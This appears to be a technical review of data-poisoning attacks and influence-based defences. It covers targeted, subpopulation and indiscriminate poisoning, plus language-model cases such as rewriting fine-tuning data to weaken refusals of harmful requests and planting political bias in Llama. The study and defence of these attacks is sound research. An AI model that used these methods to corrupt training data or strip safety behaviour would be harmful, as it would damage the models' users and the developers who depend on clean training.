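Suppose the training image has two pixels, and the attacker may change each by at most 0.1. One test image has the pixel gradient (4, 3), so raising both of the training image's pixels by 0.1 raises the test image's loss by 0.7. The table adds a second test image and shows the change that raises the average loss the most.

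| Gradient of the other test image | Average gradient | Best joint change | Effect on the two losses | Average effect | Average if attacked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3.5, 3.5) | Raise both pixels | +0.7 and +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| (−4, −2) | (0, 0.5) | Raise the second pixel | +0.3 and −0.2 | +0.05 | +0.65 |

When the gradients for two test images are (4, 3) and (3, 4), one alteration does about as much damage as two separate attacks. When they are (4, 3) and (−4, −2), almost any alteration that raises the loss on one image lowers it on the other, and the best joint attack lowers the loss on the second image.

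Gradients can also be unrelated. If 30 gradients had the same length and were all at right angles to each other, their average would be 18% as long as each one.

In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss on a test image is the image's features multiplied by the probability the model gives to the wrong label, with a sign that depends on the right label. Pictures of one dog share a label and many features, so their gradients tend to point in similar directions. A fish with similar features would have a gradient in roughly the opposite direction, because any change that makes the model call the dog a fish also makes it surer about the fish.

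The probability in this formula also gives the test images unequal weight. If two images have similar features, one classified correctly with 60% confidence contributes 40 times as much to the average gradient as one classified correctly with 99% confidence. An attack on the average loss therefore starts by targeting mostly the images whose classification is uncertain.

### Why some targets are much harder to poison

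Later attacks could poison whole networks trained from scratch. Researchers usually reported the attacks' average success over randomly chosen targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these averages hide large differences between targets.

The attacks targeted 100 test images of planes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and aimed to get each plane classified as each of the other nine classes. The attacker could subtly alter 1% of the training images but could not change their labels. The average success rate was 79%. The attack worked in all eight trials for 59% of the combinations of image and class, and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

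Xu and colleagues predict this difficulty without running any attack. They train the network 100 times on clean data, for 40 passes through the data each, and record how often it classifies a test image correctly across all passes. An image that the network almost always classifies correctly should be hard to poison, and one whose predicted label keeps changing should be easy. For plane images, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 most stable images and 94% on the 50 least stable.

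The model's confidence at the end of training is a poor substitute for stability. In a test that tried to make the model label planes as birds, its average confidence after clean training was above 99.8% for both a very stable group of images and a somewhat less stable one. The attack succeeded on 47% of the very stable group and 91% of the less stable group.

The difference also appears when only the top layer is trained, as in the dog and fish experiment. Xu and colleagues trained a new linear layer on a frozen network and selected targets that the clean model always classified correctly by the end of training. The bullseye polytope attack succeeded on 50% of the stable targets and 95% of the unstable ones. A weaker attack succeeded on 1% and 28%, respectively.

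A larger poison budget did not remove the gap between stable and unstable images. On ten stable images, raising the budget from 1% to 5% of the training data increased the attack's success rate only from 64% to 73%. On ten unstable images, the attack still worked 70% of the time with a budget of 0.1%.

These comparisons use the two extremes of the stability ranking. Across 200 randomly selected images from one class, the correlation between stability and attack success was −0.51 for bullseye polytope but only −0.14 for the main attack. The measure also failed on TinyImageNet (200 classes with 500 training images each), where the least stable targets were sometimes the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to underfitting, which makes predictions during training too noisy to be informative.

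An attack's difficulty depends on which wrong class the attacker wants, but stability doesn't take this into account. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure how far the clean model's parameters must move in one gradient step for the model to give the attacker's chosen answer. Attacks generally succeeded less often when this distance was larger. Horses were an exception, as the wrong class that was easiest to induce had a larger average distance than the one that was hardest.

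### Editing a hundred examples with Infusion

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) extended the 2017 attack to networks in which every layer is trained. It uses influence scores to choose 100 training examples, then alters them with the same pixel-gradient formula and an approximation to the Hessian that takes less compute.

The main experiment used a small image network trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which the attacker altered 0.2%. Rosser and colleagues ran 2,000 attacks, one for each pairing of 200 test images with the ten classes. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose in every attack, and the share of cases in which it was the model's top prediction rose from 10% to 37%. The share started at 10% because the model already predicted one of the ten classes for each image.

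Random noise of the same size had much less effect, so the direction of the alterations mattered. In some runs Infusion matched a much cruder attack that replaced the 100 training examples with mislabeled copies of the test image. Altered data made for one type of network sometimes worked on another, but usually less well. Retraining covered only the last of ten passes through the data, and the effect shrank when retraining lasted longer.

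Each of these image attacks targeted a single test image. The formula also allows a set of targets, and the language experiments used a set of test stories. They aimed to make a small language model, trained on children's stories, favour one animal's name over another wherever the original name was due to appear in the test stories. The attack altered 100 documents, 0.16% of those used in the final part of training. On average, the probability of the chosen animal's name rose more than that of eight other animals, but the model's top prediction changed at only about 0.1% of positions.

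In another test, a small model learned to encipher text by shifting letters along the alphabet. The attack raised the probability of a wrong shift, but the model remained confident in the right one. The attack worked best when the model already tended somewhat towards the attacker's answer. Rosser and colleagues attribute the weak language results to errors in the influence estimates and to the difficulty of altering words, which can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. They found no good evidence that the attacks would persist through full pretraining or the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

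### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting the same examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues write that Infusion has reliable effects only in vision. They ask whether influence functions choose the wrong examples in language models, or whether the usual ways of using those examples are too weak.

The target behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Luo and colleagues ranked the fine-tuning examples by their joint influence on the average log-probability of suitable replies to 300 such target questions. They took the top and bottom 2.5% of the examples and either deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses to encourage or discourage declining. They then retrained four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, keeping the order of the data fixed, and compared the results with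 those from making the same changes to randomly chosen examples.

Deletion and upweighting had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and other weights did not produce a clearer pattern. Rewriting moved the behaviour in the intended direction in all four models, and by more than rewriting random examples did. When the rewriting encouraged models to decline, the gains were largest on the types of question in the target set.

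The mean example shows why rewriting an example can have a larger effect than deleting it. Deleting one of the 10s lowers θ by 0.89, and no other single deletion lowers it further. Replacing that 10 with −90 lowers θ by 10. Deletion can only remove an example's existing contribution, whereas rewriting can also add a new one, whose direction and size depend on the new content.

Luo and colleagues use influence scores only to choose which examples to rewrite, because the scores do not predict the effects of rewriting. In these models, the scores predicted even the effects of deletion and upweighting poorly, though these are the changes they are supposed to predict. In logistic regression, by contrast, they accurately ranked the effects of removing groups of examples.

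Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when the target behaviour was refusing harmful requests, which they tested on one model. On one benchmark of such requests, where higher scores are safer, the original model scored 0.79. Deletion and upweighting left the score between 0.76 and 0.79. Rewriting the examples with the most positive scores to encourage refusal raised it to 0.88, while rewriting random examples raised it to 0.80. But the model also refused more harmless requests, and its score on a test for that problem fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

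Rewriting the same examples to discourage refusal lowered the score on harmful requests to 0.33. Rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.35, so choosing examples by influence made almost no difference on that benchmark. It mattered more on HarmBench, where the score fell from 0.84 to 0.42 with the chosen examples and to 0.63 with random ones.

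## Poisoning a subpopulation

An attacker may want a model to fail on a whole kind of input, including examples that nobody has collected yet. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) showed that a few dozen mislabelled training examples can sometimes do this while leaving most other predictions unchanged.

The attacker can add examples to the training set but has no access to the rest of it, the model's parameters, or the inputs the model will later receive. This describes someone who posts poisoned content online and waits for a developer to collect it. The attacker has separate data from the same distribution and enough computing power to train a similar model. In most of the experiments, the attacker also knows the model's architecture.

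Two numbers measure the attack's success, both computed on test examples that the attack did not use. Target damage is the rise in the error rate on the chosen subpopulation when the poison is added to the training data, and collateral damage is the rise on all other inputs. Target damage is therefore the joint influence of the poison on the subpopulation, with the sign reversed and errors counted instead of loss.

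### Choosing the subpopulation

The attacker needs a rule for deciding whether any given input belongs to the subpopulation. The model must also be able to distinguish the subpopulation from nearby inputs, or it will misclassify those too. Jagielski and colleagues tried two kinds of rule.

FeatureMatch uses annotations to define the target subpopulation, such as everyone in a census dataset with a given race, gender and level of education. This lets the attacker choose a group that is meaningful to people, but it requires annotated data, and the model may not treat the group's members similarly.

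ClusterMatch defines subpopulations by clustering a neural network's internal activations. The attacker trains a network on their own data, records its activations for each example, compresses these to a few dimensions and sorts them into 100 clusters. A new input belongs to the target subpopulation if the target cluster's centre is the nearest one. The choice of layer affects how much damage the attack does. On CIFAR-10, the average target damage over the five worst-hit clusters was 18.7 percentage points with clusters of raw pixels and 32.7 with clusters from the network's last layer. In a set of face photographs, one cluster consisted mostly of older white men and another mostly of bearded or darker-skinned men, though the clusters do not match human categories exactly.

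### What mislabelled examples can do

The simplest attack is label flipping. The attacker takes examples of the subpopulation from their own data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. Jagielski and colleagues set the number of poisoned examples relative to the subpopulation's size, so a poisoning rate of 1 means one poisoned example for each clean training example in the subpopulation.

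The table gives results, in percentage points, for ClusterMatch at a poisoning rate of 1. The models classified small photographs (CIFAR-10), gender in face photographs (UTKFace), the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) and income from census data (Adult). The small models for faces and reviews were pre-trained networks with only the last part retrained, and all the large models were pre-trained networks with every layer retrained.

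| Dataset and model | Target damage, worst subpopulation | Target damage, mean of worst five | Collateral damage, mean of worst five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 34.8 | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 73.8 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, small | 22.2 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, large | 50.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, small | 4.9 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, large | 20.4 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Adult | 37.5 | 34.3 | 1.4 |

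The paper's best-known result is a 74-point rise in error on one CIFAR-10 subpopulation. The introduction gives the number of poisoned examples as 126, but the results table gives only the average subpopulation size across three poisoning rates, which is 144. Both numbers are under 1% of the 25,000 training images. On the face data, 29 poisoned examples raised the error on one subpopulation by 50 points.

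These are the worst cases among many subpopulations, and some of the groups are tiny. A cluster with 29 of the 7,000 training faces should have about 25 faces in the test set, so a 50-point rise is about a dozen extra mistakes. Picking the largest of many such noisy measurements tends to overstate the damage a repeat of the same attack would do. This affects the averages over five subpopulations less, but those subpopulations also come from the top of the ranking.

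The collateral damage in the table is a small rise in error spread over far more inputs than the targeted damage. The five worst-hit subpopulations for the large CIFAR-10 model each made up about 0.7% of the data. A 62-point rise in error on 0.7% of inputs adds about 0.45 mistakes per hundred inputs, and a 1.3-point rise on the rest adds about 1.3, so nearly three times as many new mistakes fall outside the target as inside it. Some of the rise outside the target may be chance variation between training runs, and on film reviews the small model did slightly better outside the target after poisoning. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would see a drop of less than two points.

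ClusterMatch usually did more damage than FeatureMatch. At a poisoning rate of 2, the five worst-hit subpopulations in the census data lost an average of 36.7 points of accuracy under ClusterMatch and 19.5 under FeatureMatch. But FeatureMatch defines its groups by annotations, which make it easier to see whom an attack could hurt. For example, accuracy on Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

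The attack worked much better when the attacker knew the model's architecture. When Jagielski and colleagues chose the clusters with a different network from the one they attacked, the target damage on the large CIFAR-10 model was only about 16 points, and quadrupling the poison budget hardly changed it.

### Label flipping, influence functions and gradients

When the inputs are images, an attacker can also adjust the pixels of the mislabelled examples. The influence attack does this with Koh and Liang's pixel gradient, averaging the loss over target images from the attacker's own data. The altered images don't have to look like the originals, so the pixels can change much more than in their 2017 attack.

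Most of the computing time goes on the Hessian. Jagielski and colleagues therefore proposed a gradient attack that leaves it out. Suppose that the poisoned model is one gradient step away from the clean one, and let η be the size of the step, n the number of clean training examples and m the number of poisoned ones. The poison then changes the loss on the target set T by about

−(η/(n + m)) ∇L(T)ᵀ × (sum of ∇L(z) over the poison)

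Up to a constant factor, this is the influence function's estimate for adding data, with the identity matrix in place of H. The attack starts from flipped labels and takes 50 steps to make the poison's gradients point opposite the target's. Because the estimate sums over training examples, the attack adjusts each poisoned image independently.

An attack that leaves out the Hessian ignores how strongly the clean data constrain each parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and the target gradient is (1, 1). One poisoned example has the gradient (−1, 0) and another has (0, −1). The gradient attack scores them equally, but the influence function predicts that the second will do a hundred times as much damage.

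Jagielski and colleagues compared the attacks on ten subpopulations of the face data. The table gives the mean target damage in percentage points.

| Attack | Small model, rate 0.5 | Small model, rate 1 | Small model, rate 2 | Large model, rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 3.2 | 8.4 | 12.2 | 23.5 |
| Gradient | 4.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 | 18.2 |
| Influence function | 23.8 | 38.6 | 35.2 | timed out |

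The gradient attack was much faster than the influence attack but did far less damage. It took about 40 seconds on the small model, while the influence attack took 5.4 hours. But the influence attack did more damage at a poisoning rate of 0.5 than the gradient attack did with four times as much poison. The paper's introduction describes the gradient attack as performing better, which these results support only for speed.

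Neither method helped against the large model. The influence attack would have taken more than a day per subpopulation, and the gradient attack did less damage than the flipped labels it started from. Jagielski and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that influence functions work poorly on deep networks. The most damaging attacks in their paper, those on large models, therefore used no influence estimate.

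### Targets that share a subpopulation

Clusters can also help an attacker who has a fixed list of test images. A joint attack needs images with similar gradients, and images from the same cluster tend to have them.

Jagielski and colleagues repeated the 2017 attack on dog pictures with other sets of 30 pictures, again altering a single training image. They compared ten randomly drawn sets with ten that each came from a single cluster. Among the five most successful attacks of each kind, the success rate averaged 24% for random sets and 60% for clusters. The attack failed completely on some sets of both kinds.

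They also tested Witches' Brew, an attack by Geiping and colleagues that slightly changes training images so that their gradients match the one the attacker wants. With 500 poisoned images, it flipped an average of 7.2% of the 30 targets when they were chosen at random from one class, and 13.4% when they came from one cluster within a class. The paper therefore describes the attack as 86% more effective on a subpopulation. Most attacks on clusters still failed on most of their targets, but the best one flipped 95%, compared with 30% for the best random set.

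### Models that decide group by group

Jagielski and colleagues prove that some learning algorithms cannot defend against this kind of poisoning. The theorem assumes that the data fall into k non-overlapping subpopulations, that the learner has access to each input's subpopulation, and that there are only two labels. The learner assigns one label to each subpopulation, based only on the training labels within it. They call such a learner locally dependent. To make the fewest training errors, it must choose the majority label in each subpopulation.

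The attack adds a copy of every training example in the smallest subpopulation, with its label flipped. The two labels are then tied, and the learner cannot distinguish the genuine examples from the poisoned ones. One more flipped example would break the tie in favor of the flipped label. The smallest of k subpopulations contains at most n/k of the n training examples, so n/k poisoned examples are enough. The attack often needs far fewer. With 1,000 training examples and five subpopulations, n/k is 200, but if the smallest subpopulation makes up 1% of the distribution, 20 poisoned examples are enough with a probability above 99%.

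In such a model, as in the majority rule that Saunshi and colleagues used, the influence of a group of training examples can differ greatly from the sum of their individual influences. If the attacker adds 150 mislabelled examples to 100 correct ones, removing any one of the 150 changes no predictions, but removing all of them corrects every prediction in the subpopulation.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. Jagielski and colleagues cite work by Feldman showing that nearest-neighbour classifiers, mixture models and some linear models with more parameters than data behave this way, and suggesting that neural networks do too. Their own results fit this only partly, as no subpopulation fell to zero accuracy even with twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones. The theorem establishes that an attack needing few poisoned examples exists for every dataset, but not that an attacker who cannot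 see the data will find it. It also covers only defences that work from the training data alone. A developer with a trusted, carefully labelled validation set could notice a jump in one group's error if the set included enough of that group and someone checked it separately.

### How existing defences did

TRIM trains a model, discards the examples with the highest loss and trains again, repeating this until the selection stops changing. Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned examples. On the small face model at a poisoning rate of 2, it cut the target damage on the two worst-hit subpopulations from 48 to −2 points and from 31 to 6. On another subpopulation, it increased the damage slightly, from 24 to 26. SEVER, which looks for outliers among the gradients, was also inconsistent.

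TRIM can backfire, as Jagielski and colleagues showed with artificial data. They trained a logistic regression on three groups of 20 examples and added 30 mislabelled examples to one group. The mislabelled examples outnumbered the genuine ones in that group, so the model learned the wrong label there and had a high loss on the genuine examples. TRIM therefore removed genuine examples while keeping mislabelled ones.

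They also tried two defences against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a trigger that later changes the model's behaviour. Both defences search the network's internal activations for small anomalous groups. On the small face model, activation clustering found every poisoned example but removed 25.7% of the training set to do so, and target damage fell only from 22 to 19 points. Spectral signatures found 45% of the poison, and target damage rose to 29 points. On film reviews, neither defence found even half of the poison.

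### Why some subpopulations are easier to poison

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied these differences in linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. They defined a subpopulation's difficulty as the smallest number of poisoned examples that makes the model misclassify at least half of the subpopulation, divided by the size of the clean training set. Nobody knows the true minimum, so they estimated it with the best of several strong attacks. They ran the attacks on over 12,000 subpopulations in artificial two-dimensional datasets and on 2,736 groups in the census data.

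Nearly every subpopulation was easy to poison when the two classes overlapped heavily, but the difficulty varied widely when the classes were well separated. Among the subpopulations illustrated for one well-separated dataset, the easiest needed poison equal to about 5% of the training set and the hardest about 36%.

The loss difference best predicted how hard a subpopulation was to poison. It is the lowest loss on the clean training data among models that get at least half of the subpopulation wrong, minus the clean model's loss on that data. The subpopulation's size did not predict difficulty, and neither did the clean model's accuracy or loss on the subpopulation.

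This follows from what training minimises. Write C for the total loss on the clean data and P for the total loss on the poison. Regularisation aside, training will prefer a model w that fails on the subpopulation to the clean model c only if

P(c) − P(w) ≥ C(w) − C(c)

The right-hand side is the loss difference, which the poisoned examples together have to offset. If the difference is 60 and each poisoned example's loss can be at most 3 lower under w than under c, the attacker needs at least 20 examples. A subpopulation at the edge of the data may have a small loss difference, because the boundary can move past it without changing many other predictions. A subpopulation close to the boundary can still have a large loss difference if it lies among other examples with the same label, because a flat boundary cannot move past it without misclassifying its neighbours too.

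Some of the correlation comes from the design of the attacks, which steer the model towards candidates for w. The number of examples an attack needs can depend heavily on how well the attacker chooses w. In one illustration from Rose and colleagues, poisoning the same subpopulation took 87 examples with a good choice and 647 with a poor one.

It is harder to predict difficulty from what a group means. Among some low-income groups that were similar in size and that the clean model classified perfectly, the attack was easier when more people with the same features had high incomes. This makes sense because those people's labels already push the model toward the prediction the attacker wants. But difficulty still varied widely between groups with nearly the same share of high earners. For example, among women in clerical jobs, it was 0.07 for those recorded as "not in family" and only 0.02 for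 those recorded as "unmarried".

### Larger models and the size of the group

A more flexible model can bend its decision boundary around a subpopulation, which shrinks the loss difference. In the extreme case, which is the setting of the impossibility theorem, the model can get the subpopulation wrong without increasing its loss elsewhere, so the poison only has to outweigh the subpopulation's own clean examples.

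In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are easier to poison. They ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on census data, online comments that a model had to classify as toxic or not, and photographs of celebrities. They used annotations to define all the subpopulations. Their attacker flips the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones, so a ratio of two poisoned examples to one clean one means flipping the labels of two thirds of the subpopulation.

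At that ratio, average target damage was higher in the largest models than in the smallest, by a relative 89% on the census data, 45% on the comments and 22% on the photographs. With equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, the largest and smallest photograph models did equally badly. Jagielski and colleagues had also found their large models more vulnerable, although some of their comparisons changed the architecture or the number of retrained layers as well.

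The effect of model size depended on the size of the group. The smallest groups were hard to poison in any model, with an average target damage of 4 points on the comments and 9 on the photographs. Poisoning damaged the largest groups about equally in all models. For groups of intermediate size, the damage could differ greatly between models. Poisoning a group of 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists lowered the accuracy of BERT Tiny, the smallest model, by 2 points and that of the larger BERT Medium by 82.

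Small groups are hard to poison, even though the theorem's attack targets the smallest subpopulation. These results are compatible because the theorem is about groups that the learner treats as units, and a very small annotated group may not be one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model does not extend the wrong label from the poisoned examples to the rest of such a group. Groups were also harder to poison when the model had to infer the defining feature from an image than when the data included it explicitly.

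Gupta and colleagues found that larger groups were easier to poison, while Rose and colleagues found that size made no difference. The two studies used different models and also measured different things. Rose and colleagues counted how many poisoned examples an attack needs, whereas Gupta and colleagues fixed the budget as a share of the group's size and measured the damage. Suppose one group has 100 examples, another has 1,000, and each takes 150 poisoned examples to flip. The groups are equally hard to poison by Rose and colleagues' measure, but a budget of half the group's size gives the attacker 50 poisoned examples for the small group and 500 for the large one, so only the large one flips.

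### Poisoning a topic in a language model

For a language model, the subpopulation might be all prompts about a topic or all texts that contain a certain phrase. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2021) demonstrated such an attack on older language systems. Fifty poisoned examples led a sentiment classifier to rate texts that mentioned James Bond as positive. None of the fifty contained the name, so a developer who searched the training data for it would not have found them.

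A developer who notices that a model is oddly hostile to some person or cause can also write test prompts on that topic and rank the training examples by their joint influence on the answers. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on LIMA, a collection of about 1,000 instructions with good responses, after adding 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. The biased responses answered the question but included some criticism. Negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion.

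For each topic they used ten test questions with two possible answers, and they marked the negative answer as correct. A training example with a positive influence on these questions therefore makes the model more negative.

The gradient methods in the comparison save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, instead of removing examples and retraining. At each checkpoint, they measure how closely a training example's gradient matches that of a test question. If the two match, a training step on the example also makes the marked answer more likely. This helps when 50 poisoned examples all push the model toward the same answer. Removing any one of them may change little, as in the majority-vote model, but each one's gradient can still match the test question's.

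LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, averages these matches over the checkpoints, whereas f-INE uses their whole distribution. At each checkpoint, f-INE calculates the match between the test question and a random batch of training data that includes the example, then does the same for a batch without it. The example's influence measures how easily the two resulting sets of scores can be told apart.

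To get a number, f-INE sets a threshold and guesses from each score which of the two sets it belongs to. If a is the rate of one kind of mistake and b the rate of the other, the influence is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − Φ⁻¹(b)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With 16% of each kind of mistake, μ is about 2, which is the value for two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. f-INE tries many thresholds and keeps the μ that is largest in magnitude.

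For Biden, f-INE placed more than 60% of the poisoned instructions in the top 20% of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS. A random order would place 20% of them there. f-INE also ranked them better than LESS for abortion, and its scores varied less across three training runs, which matters because gradient methods can score the same example very differently depending only on when it appears in training.

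One poisoned example was a short story in which Biden remembers his childhood, with a few doubtful remarks about his ideals. LESS scored it 0.04 and did not rank it among the most influential examples. Its gradient matched the test question's strongly at some checkpoints but not on average. f-INE scored it 2.64, which put it in the top 10%.

f-INE's scores lose additivity over test examples, because they measure an effect relative to the noise around it. Suppose an example has μ = 1 on each of two test questions, with the same amount of noise in both. If one adds up the raw matches for the two questions first, the effect doubles. When the noise in the two is independent it grows by a factor of only about 1.4, so μ for the pair is 1.4. When the noise is identical it doubles as well, and μ stays at 1. Someone who wants to know an example's joint influence on a topic must therefore decide whether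 to combine the questions before or after scoring.

This kind of tracing requires a lot of information in advance. Panda and colleagues knew which topics to test and the direction of the bias. Their test questions came from the same earlier study as the poisoned instructions, so they probably matched the poison more closely than a developer's own questions would. They also had 100 checkpoints from the training run, and they found less of the poison with f-INE when they used only 60 or 80. Someone who downloads a finished model has neither the checkpoints nor, usually, the training data.

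The method still only ranks the training examples and gives no cutoff between poisoned and clean ones. In an experiment of this size, the top 20% is about 220 examples. Someone who read all of them would find a little over 30 of the 50 poisoned instructions about Biden, but the rest would remain in the training data.

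## Poisoning that lowers accuracy on the whole test distribution

Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to lower a model's accuracy on the whole test distribution, so its target set is a representative sample of that distribution. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, also call it an availability attack, because it makes a system less usable for legitimate tasks. Early attacks did little damage to neural networks, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to 78% by changing 2.5% of its training images.

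### An optimisation problem with training inside it

The attacker wants poison P that leaves the trained model with the highest possible loss on fresh data. Since the attacker cannot measure that loss directly, a validation set V stands in for the fresh data:

maximise L(V, θ(P)) over P, where θ(P) minimises the training loss on D and P together

D is the clean training data, and the poison budget limits the size of the poison set P. This is bilevel optimisation, in which an outer objective depends on the solution of an inner problem, here training the model. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe it as a game in which the attacker moves first and the developer responds by training. The attacker wants to raise the loss on the validation set V, and that rise is the joint influence of P on V with the sign reversed. Because the attack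 is tuned to V, researchers have to measure its success on separate test data.

The validation loss depends on the poison only through the trained parameters. To improve the poison by small steps, the attacker therefore needs a product of two factors:

gradient for the poison = ∇L(V)ᵀ × (derivative of θ(P) with respect to P)

The second factor is the hard one, because it describes how the result of training changes when the data changes. The influence function estimates this factor for a model trained to the minimum of a convex loss.

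An attacker can simplify the problem by maximising the training loss instead, which is the same loss the developer minimises. But poison can raise the training loss without changing the test predictions much. For example, two copies of an image with different labels add to the training loss no matter what the model predicts for them.

### Why the poisons have to work together

Engstrom and colleagues call lowering accuracy on the whole test distribution strictly harder than attacking chosen test examples. One reason is that the gradients of varied test examples largely cancel out, so their average is close to zero if the model generalises well.

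In the mean-estimation example, the ten training numbers have a mean of 2 and the test points are 0 and 4. Moving θ from 2 by e in either direction raises the total test loss by e². The table shows what happens when the attacker may raise or lower training numbers by 10.

| Change to the training data | New θ | Rise in total test loss | Sum of the rises from each change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one number | 3 | 1 | 1 |
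| Raise two numbers | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Raise one and lower another | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Raise five numbers | 7 | 25 | 5 |

An attacker who scores each change separately will rate raising a number and lowering it as equally good. Together those two changes cancel out, while two changes in the same direction do twice as much damage as adding their separate scores would predict. Attackers therefore optimise all the poisons together instead of picking the ones with the best individual scores.

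An attack that recomputes its gradients after every step coordinates the poisons automatically. Once θ has moved to 2.1, the two test gradients are 2.1 and −1.9, so they no longer cancel, and the gradient for every training number now points towards increasing that number. In a real network, the test gradients rarely cancel exactly even at the start, so the attack usually has an initial direction to follow.

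Uncoordinated poison, such as random label flipping, can be weak. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 images of handwritten digits. Logistic regression fell from 90.1% to 83.0% accuracy. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. With only 2,000 test images, a loss that small could be due to chance.

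### From support vector machines to neural networks

In their 2012 attack on support vector machines, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov calculated the second factor exactly, from the equations that hold at the trained minimum. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues approximated it by working back through some of the training steps, which is closer to what metagradients do. Many of these attacks created their poisoned examples one at a time, which takes too much computing for a deep network or a large dataset.

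Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied attacks that get past data sanitisation, which filters out suspicious examples before training. One of their methods splits the bilevel problem into two steps. The attacker first picks a bad model, usually by training on data with many flipped labels, and then looks for a smaller amount of poison that would make training produce that model. Koh et al. also proved that if poison can produce a given bad model at all, copies of two distinct examples often suffice, although every copy counts towards the budget.

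Lu and colleagues moved on to neural networks in 2022. They trained a second network to generate the poison, which let them produce tens of thousands of poisoned examples at once. Each update to this network accounted for how the developer's model would respond. Even so, adding 3% poison lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points for a small digit classifier and 5.5 points for ResNet-18, a larger image network, on CIFAR-10.

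### Gradient Cancelling

An attacker who could overwrite a model's parameters directly would do far more damage than one who poisons its training data. On the same digit classifier, a direct change to the parameters lowered accuracy by 24.8 points, though it was smaller than the change the poison had caused. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) asked whether the earlier attacks were badly optimised or whether poisoning cannot produce some bad models.

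For training to stop at a bad model w, the average gradient over all the data must be zero there. If ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, this requires

g_clean(w) + ε g_poison(w) = 0

where each g is an average gradient. With ε = 0.03, the average poison gradient has to be about 33 times as long as the average clean gradient and point in the opposite direction. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) describes the same pattern of large, opposing gradients as a common feature of indiscriminate attacks.

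Gradient Cancelling, the attack that Lu and colleagues built on this condition, starts with a bad model made by changing the parameters directly. It then takes a random sample of clean images, keeps their labels, and adjusts the pixels to bring the left-hand side of the equation as close to zero as possible. The attack optimizes the poisoned images jointly, because each image's adjustment depends on the gradient that remains after counting all the others. It doesn't have to retrain the model during the search, because w stays fixed.

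The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy ResNet-18 lost when trained on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of added poison. Its clean accuracy was 95.0%. Gradient matching is the method behind Witches' Brew, adapted here to lower overall accuracy.

| Attack | 3% poison | 10% poison | As much poison as clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cancelling | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| The 2022 attack | 5.5 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
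| Gradient matching | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.8 |

Logistic regression on digits lost 23 points of accuracy with 3% poisoned training data. Khan and Abusaqer's random label flips lowered the same kind of model's accuracy by 7 points with 20% of labels flipped, though they trained on fewer images.

### How clean data outweighs the poison

Some bad models are impossible to produce by poisoning. Suppose a logistic regression has one parameter w and predicts a label from the sign of w times a feature. In the clean data, the feature is always 1 or −1, and the correct label is its sign. The attacker wants w = −0.1, which misclassifies every example.

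At that value of w, each clean example pushes w up with a strength of 0.525, and each mislabelled copy pushes it down with a strength of 0.475. The clean examples push harder because the model misclassifies them, and the logistic loss has larger gradients on mistakes. The attacker therefore needs 1.11 mislabelled examples for every clean one.

A poisoned example with a feature of 12.8 would push w down with a strength of 2.78, so 0.19 poisoned examples per clean one would be enough. Larger features don't help, because the model assigns the poisoned label such a high probability that the gradient shrinks. For w = −1, which gives equally inaccurate but more confident predictions, the attacker needs at least 2.6 poisoned examples per clean one, however large the features are.

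Lu and colleagues turn this into a general threshold. For logistic regression, the smallest ε that can produce w is

τ = w·g_clean(w) / 0.28

or zero if that is negative. The number 0.28 is the most that one poisoned example can contribute in the direction of w. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because its gradient keeps growing with the error, so a tiny share of sufficiently extreme poison can produce any model. In the mean example, moving a single number far enough takes θ anywhere.

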